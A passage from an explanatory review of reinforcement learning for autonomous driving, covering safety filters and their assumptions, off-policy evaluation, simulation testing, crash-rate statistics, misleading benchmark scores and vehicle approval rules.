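Some recent driving studies use parts of this approach without its full guarantee. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a car to cross simulated intersections and repeatedly adjusts risky actions to move them back towards a feasible set. Collision rates on the three tasks, which included left and right turns, were 2.0, 3.0 and 3.2% lower with the risk component than without it. The component that helps the policy interpret the scene made a bigger difference, with rates 10.4, 3.8 and 3.8% lower than when it was removed.

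*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) adds a shield, another name for a filter, to a policy that merges onto a motorway. The shield greatly reduced safety violations during training, but the finished system still had two collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic, a rate of 0.5% (the study gives it as 0.05). One suggested improvement is to add collision constraints to the controller that plans the detailed trajectory. The shield seems to have checked the decision to merge but not the path the car then followed.

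Hu and colleagues say that external safety checkers generally reduce performance, so their GTR2L system, covered in the discussion of exploration, learns a flexible margin instead. It subtracts this margin from the predicted distance to each nearby vehicle. One network outputs a caution factor between 0 and 1, and the margin is larger when the prediction is more uncertain. However, the formula also multiplies the margin by the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution, which makes it less than a tenth of its nominal size about 8% of the time. This randomness may help training by varying the conditions, but the system can't guarantee safety with a margin that sometimes almost disappears.

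Xu and Alrifaee use the barrier condition as a training reward. In simplified form, the reward is zero when an action satisfies the condition and falls in proportion to the violation, to a minimum of −1. In simulations of model-sized cars at a four-way intersection, they compared this reward with ones based on distance and on time to collision. The barrier reward gave the best overall performance and was less sensitive to its settings. This approach needs less computation than solving an optimisation problem at every step, but the trained policy can still choose an action that violates the condition.

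### When the assumptions fail

A filter's guarantee applies to the scene that the perception system reports. In the car-following example, suppose the true gap is 37 metres instead of 40, and the car ahead is travelling at 13 metres per second instead of 15. The filter still permits an acceleration of −1.67 m/s², but the true limit is −3.6 m/s². If engineers know that errors never exceed 3 metres for the gap and 2 metres per second for the speed, they can have the filter subtract those amounts from every measurement. In this example, the car will then brake at 3.6 m/s² even when the measurements are correct.

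Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system also needs verifying, to show that its errors stay within the bounds the filter assumes. This is hard to do for a neural network that processes camera images. A bound on distance error doesn't help if the network misses a vehicle altogether. In an end-to-end system, the filter also needs a separate source of object positions, because the policy doesn't produce them.

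The filter also assumes that other drivers stay within certain limits. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², it stops in 5 metres less. Starting from the 43-metre gap calculated earlier, the ego vehicle would then hit it at about 6 m/s if it accelerated during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s². The ego vehicle could probably brake harder and avoid this. But if the lead car runs into a stationary lorry, it may stop almost instantly, which is more abrupt than any realistic braking assumption allows for.

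Reachable sets that contain only legal movements have the same weakness. They exclude a driver running a red light, so a plan can pass the check and still end in a collision. This doesn't strictly break the guarantee, since the other driver caused the crash, but the passengers can still be hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly address this by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

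Assuming worse behaviour makes the ego vehicle too cautious. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 43 metres is more than two seconds long, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into it. Each driver who does so makes the gap unsafe again, so the ego vehicle has to drop back repeatedly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give another example, a car that changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed, and reject this rule because the car would block traffic.

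The choice of assumptions also affects how well a filter works with a policy trained on human driving. A driver who follows the two-second rule at 20 metres per second keeps a gap of 40 metres, which breaks the 43-metre version of RSS. If the drivers in a log usually kept 30 metres, a policy that imitates them will repeatedly close the gap towards 30 metres, and the filter will widen it again. The car may alternate between braking and accelerating, and the filter will control much of the driving instead of the policy.

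An engineer could penalise these gaps during offline training, but if nearly every recorded driver followed too closely, the log would contain few examples of what to do at 43 metres. The engineer could also raise the ego vehicle's assumed guaranteed braking from 4 to 5.2 m/s², which would make 30 metres acceptable. That is justified if tests show that the car can always brake that hard, including on a wet road with worn tyres. If the engineer raises the figure only to stop the filter from intervening, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the car.

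## Testing whether the trained policy is safe

A filter's proof holds only under its assumptions, and most learned policies have no proof, so developers have to measure how the policy drives. The tests range from calculations on recorded data, which endanger nobody, to driving on public roads. More realistic tests generally cost more, so developers can repeat them less often.

### Estimating performance from the log

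Off-policy evaluation uses drives recorded by one driver to estimate how well another policy would do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes the basic method, importance sampling. It gives each recorded drive a weight, which is higher if the new policy would be more likely than the recorded driver to take the same actions. For a drive of H steps, the weight is

ρ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H)]

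where π is the new policy and μ is the recorded driver. The estimate is the average of each drive's total reward multiplied by its weight. This is correct on average if μ is known and the recorded drivers sometimes took every action the new policy might take. However, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the length of the drive. Researchers call this the "curse of horizon".

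Suppose that at each tenth of a second, drivers behind a slow car are equally likely to hold their speed or ease off, and the new policy holds its speed 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 if the driver held their speed and by 0.8 if they eased off. After eight seconds, or 80 steps, a drive with equal numbers of each action has a weight of about 0.2, while one in which the driver always held their speed has a weight of about 2.2 million. The average squared weight is 1.04⁸⁰, or about 23, so 1,000 recorded drives give roughly as precise an estimate as 43 drives by the new policy. For a one-minute drive, the average squared weight is about 17 billion, and the log is practically useless for this estimate.

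A policy that always takes the same action in a given state is even harder to evaluate, because a recorded drive gets zero weight if even one of its actions differs from the policy's. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the variance is exponential even if the recorded actions were uniformly random, although data that varied should be enough to evaluate any policy.

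Two refinements reduce the variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the steps up to that point. Doubly robust estimation starts with a critic's estimate and uses the weights only to correct it. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) used both with Waymo's recordings of human drivers to evaluate a policy trained in simulation. Drives lasted up to 80 steps, and the reward was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. Both methods had a typical error above 10 in every setting. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, a car penalised by 1 at every step would score about −10, so errors this large make the estimates useless.

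A third method compares how often the two policies reach each kind of state and action, which avoids the long product. Increasing the log from 500 to 2,000 drives only reduced its typical error from 0.040 to 0.038. The likely reason is that human drivers almost never left the road or hit anything, so the estimated penalty stayed near zero however the new policy drove, and recording more of the same drivers can't fix this.

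Li and colleagues therefore add a limited number of new drives, called probes, aimed at situations that the new policy often reaches and the log rarely contains. They choose the probes to minimise the sum, over all states and actions, of

(new policy's share of time)² / (data's share of time)

This sum is 1 when the new policy's shares match the data's. If the new policy spends 10% of its time pulling out and the data only 1%, the sum is 0.1² / 0.01 + 0.9² / 0.99 = 1.8. If pulling out makes up only 0.1% of the data, the sum is 10.8. Adding 50 probes to 1,000 recorded drives reduced the typical error from 0.038 to 0.011, while adding 50 ordinary drives by the new policy reduced it to 0.023. The probes ran in a simulator, and on a road they would deliberately take a car into the situations with the least evidence. The method estimates average performance, and the team leaves estimating the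 worst outcomes to future work.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest driving test measures how far the policy's plan for a recorded scene is from the path the human driver took. This test is open-loop because the plan doesn't affect what the policy sees next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from comma.ai, compares three policies for openpilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The policy with the smallest error on held-out recordings (0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the others) failed when its own actions determined what it saw next.

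NAVSIM measures safety and progress instead of distance from the human driver's path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop, because the policy plans only once and the recorded traffic doesn't respond. The second version adds a second planning stage, where the policy is given views that depend on where its first plan led. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that these two-stage scores agree well with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, while distance from the human driver's path has almost no relation to them.

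*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for eight systems on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop test in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive.

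Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they report that the version of Bench2Drive they used counts slow driving in a separate efficiency score and relaxes the time limit. The drop may be partly due to chance, since scores for the same system vary by about five points between runs. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only eight systems.

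Closed-loop tests with replayed traffic show whether a policy can correct its own small errors, but they can't test manoeuvres that need another driver's cooperation. These tests can produce false collisions, and they can also miss collisions that would happen on the road, because a replayed car may pass safely where a real driver would have swerved into someone else. Reactive traffic can test these cases, but how well depends on how closely its simulated drivers resemble real ones. A result is more convincing if it holds in both kinds of traffic and with more than one model of other drivers.

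### Creating dangerous situations

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so researchers also create adversarial scenarios, such as a car cutting in or stopping in the lane. These are good for finding failures, but they don't show how often the policy would crash in real driving. Suppose a policy crashes in 30% of simulated cut-ins. That means about one crash in 3,300 hours of real driving if such a cut-in happens once in 1,000 hours, but about one in 33 hours if it happens once in 10 hours.

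Importance sampling is more useful here, because the tester controls how often dangerous situations occur. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted each crash by how likely that behaviour is in normal traffic. They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The estimated crash rate depends on their model of normal traffic, so it will be too low if the model makes cut-ins too rare.

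Researchers have also driven a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. Track tests can reveal problems that simulators often miss, such as sensor delays, worn brakes or a slippery surface. But they are slow, and 30 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of almost 10%.

### How much driving is enough?

The CQL policy that Guillen-Perez trained on Waymo's recordings collided in 41 of 1,000 test scenarios. The 95% interval for a rate p measured over n drives is approximately

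p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.041 and n = 1,000, the interval is 4.1% ± 1.2 points, or about 2.9% to 5.3%. It covers only chance differences between scenarios, not differences that would come from training the policy again. Comparing policies takes more scenarios. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 4% and 3% requires about 5,300 scenarios per policy, unless both policies drive the same scenarios and the analysis accounts for the pairing.

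The 1,000 scenarios last about nine seconds each, or 2.5 hours in total, so 41 collisions amount to about 16 an hour. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports a human rate of about 4.7 police-reported crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one crash in about 8,500 hours. The comparison is rough because Waymo's recordings favour busy scenes and a simulator counts every contact, however slight. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the simulated rate is around 140,000 times the human rate.

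Even a perfect score in this test would not show that the policy is as safe as the human benchmark. If the true collision rate per drive is p, the chance of no collisions in 1,000 drives is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a perfect score is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. That rate means about three collisions in the 2.5 hours of driving, or 1.2 an hour, which is about 10,000 times the human benchmark.

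A tester would need about 10 million nine-second scenarios without a crash to show with the same confidence that a policy crashes no more often than that benchmark. The Waymo dataset has about 450,000 training scenarios. Rerunning them wouldn't make up the shortfall, because it adds no new kinds of situation.

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

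| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that a system is 20% better than humans (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 500 years |

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put the human rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. This lowers the first figure to about 250 million miles. The calculations also assume that the car stays the same throughout. A retrained policy may drive differently, so the developer can't simply add its miles to those of the previous version.

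A developer can compare rates of less serious crashes much sooner. Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.7 for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.6 and 2.8. These results are strong evidence about the whole system in the places where it drove, but they don't show how much any one training method contributed.

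### How good scores can mislead

Scores that combine progress and safety can hide crashes. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A policy that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route therefore scores 50, which is higher than the 45 given to a policy that stops safely after 45% of the route.

NAVSIM can be generous to cars that don't move. Its original score for each scene is

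no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

By this formula, a car that stays parked while nobody hits it gets full marks for everything except progress, and scores 7/12, or 58%.

Noguchi and Yamamoto's combined score multiplies route completion in ordinary scenes by the share of emergencies without a collision, so policies with similar scores can crash at very different rates. The policy that only copied the pseudo-expert scored 19.6 and crashed in 38.2% of emergencies, while the one whose data included random driving scored 18.2 and crashed in 74.7%. Another of their scores multiplies the shares of ordinary and emergency scenes without a collision, and so ignores progress. The policy that completed only 16% of its routes ranked second on this score among the eight they tested.

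The standard deviation of costs can show whether a low average includes a few very bad drives. In the safe-exploration tests by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, CPO had an average cost of 2.00 on Waymo scenarios, with a standard deviation of 6.38. Each violation adds 2 to the cost, so the average is equivalent to one violation per scenario, but the standard deviation would be zero if every scenario had exactly one. A policy with no cost in nine scenarios out of ten and a cost of 20 in the tenth would have the same average and a standard deviation of 6, much closer to the reported figure.

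Selim and colleagues' ten checkpoints span only 18,000 updates of a training run lasting up to 250,000, so the spread in their results is a poor guide to how policies trained from other random starting points (seeds) would drive.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya used four seeds, but their significance tests compared only scenarios, and their effect sizes look too large. Predictions raised PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo from 81% to 90%, a net gain of about 90 scenarios in 1,000. By the study's own formula, the effect size could be at most about 0.3, but the study reports 0.85. Perhaps the calculation left out the scenarios in which the outcome didn't change.

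Choosing settings on the test set also inflates the result. Selim and colleagues chose their penalty strengths by comparing scores on Test14-Hard and Test14-Random, two of the sets on which they report results. If four settings are equally good and their scores vary by about one point through chance, the highest-scoring one will on average look one point better than it is. Many of ICDP's gains were only one to three points.

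A policy can also adapt to one simulator. Noguchi and Yamamoto's may have, since they trained and tested it in the same one. Keswani and Bhattacharyya kept the simulator but changed the source of the scenarios. OnCRPO reached its destination in 90% of Waymo scenarios after training on nuPlan, compared with 82% after training on Waymo. But training on nuPlan also gave it a higher cost, 7.61 compared with 2.61, so the more dangerous policy would have looked better on success rate alone.

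*NAVSIM* (2024) notes that rule-based planners do well in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. A comparison that includes only learned policies may therefore leave out the strongest baseline, which can make modest progress look larger than it is.

### Questions to ask of a safety claim

1. Does the paper report collisions separately from progress, and how often the car finished its route?
2. How many hours did the policy drive in the test, and how wide is the interval around its collision rate?
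3. Did the researchers train the policy several times from scratch?
4. Did they choose their settings on scenes outside the test set?
5. Does the result hold in both replayed and reactive traffic, and in a second simulator?
6. How did a good rule-based planner do in the same test?
7. Did the test include emergencies, and how common are they on real roads?

Guillen-Perez's study does well on the first question, but it gives no intervals, repeated training runs or rule-based comparison.

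### What has reached real vehicles

Reinforcement learning has been used on real roads for years, but mostly in limited roles or alongside other methods. Kendall and colleagues' lane-following car learned on the road itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained speed controllers in a simulator built from recorded motorway driving, then ran them in a test with 100 cars near Nashville. The controllers adjusted the cars' cruise control to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, while people steered.

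openpilot reached ordinary drivers. comma.ai collected about two months of data from 500 users of its simulator-trained policies. The learned policy steers, and a conventional cruise control system with radar manages the speed. The training lets the policy experience its own mistakes in simulation but uses human driving as the model to follow, so it is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. The published road results measure how people used the system rather than how often it crashed.

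*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia driving model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Nvidia tested the model in a car on city streets and reports a response time of 99 milliseconds. That speed is fast enough for a real car, but such a demonstration can't establish a crash rate.

Waymo researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), but tested the policy only in simulation. In a 2025 company post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo describes using reinforcement learning in simulation to improve its driving system. The post doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of imitation, sensors, maps or safety checks.

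There is less evidence for offline reinforcement learning. Selim and colleagues tested a truck driven by such a policy on a test track, but reported only qualitative results. As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a crash rate for driverless service on public roads that uses a policy trained this way.

### What approval rules ask for

Approval rules generally apply to the whole vehicle or driving system, whatever the training method. The main European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must document its safety analysis and allow an audit of how it manages safety. Authorities also test the vehicle on tracks and roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible for that purpose.

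The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the earlier calculation, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that a system meets this limit. This is one reason regulators accept a combination of analysis, simulation and road testing.

In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed the text of an international regulation on automated driving that takes a similar approach. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough, together with audits, tests and monitoring after launch. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", and the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

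The United States has no equivalent federal approval for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. Some states add conditions. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing and for public deployment.

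A safety case for a learned policy would have to cover the training data, the situations in which the car may drive, the tests and the safety filter's assumptions. Under Europe's type-approval rules, a manufacturer also has to notify the authority of changes that affect the approved system. Retraining the policy could therefore require new tests, even if the car's hardware stays the same.
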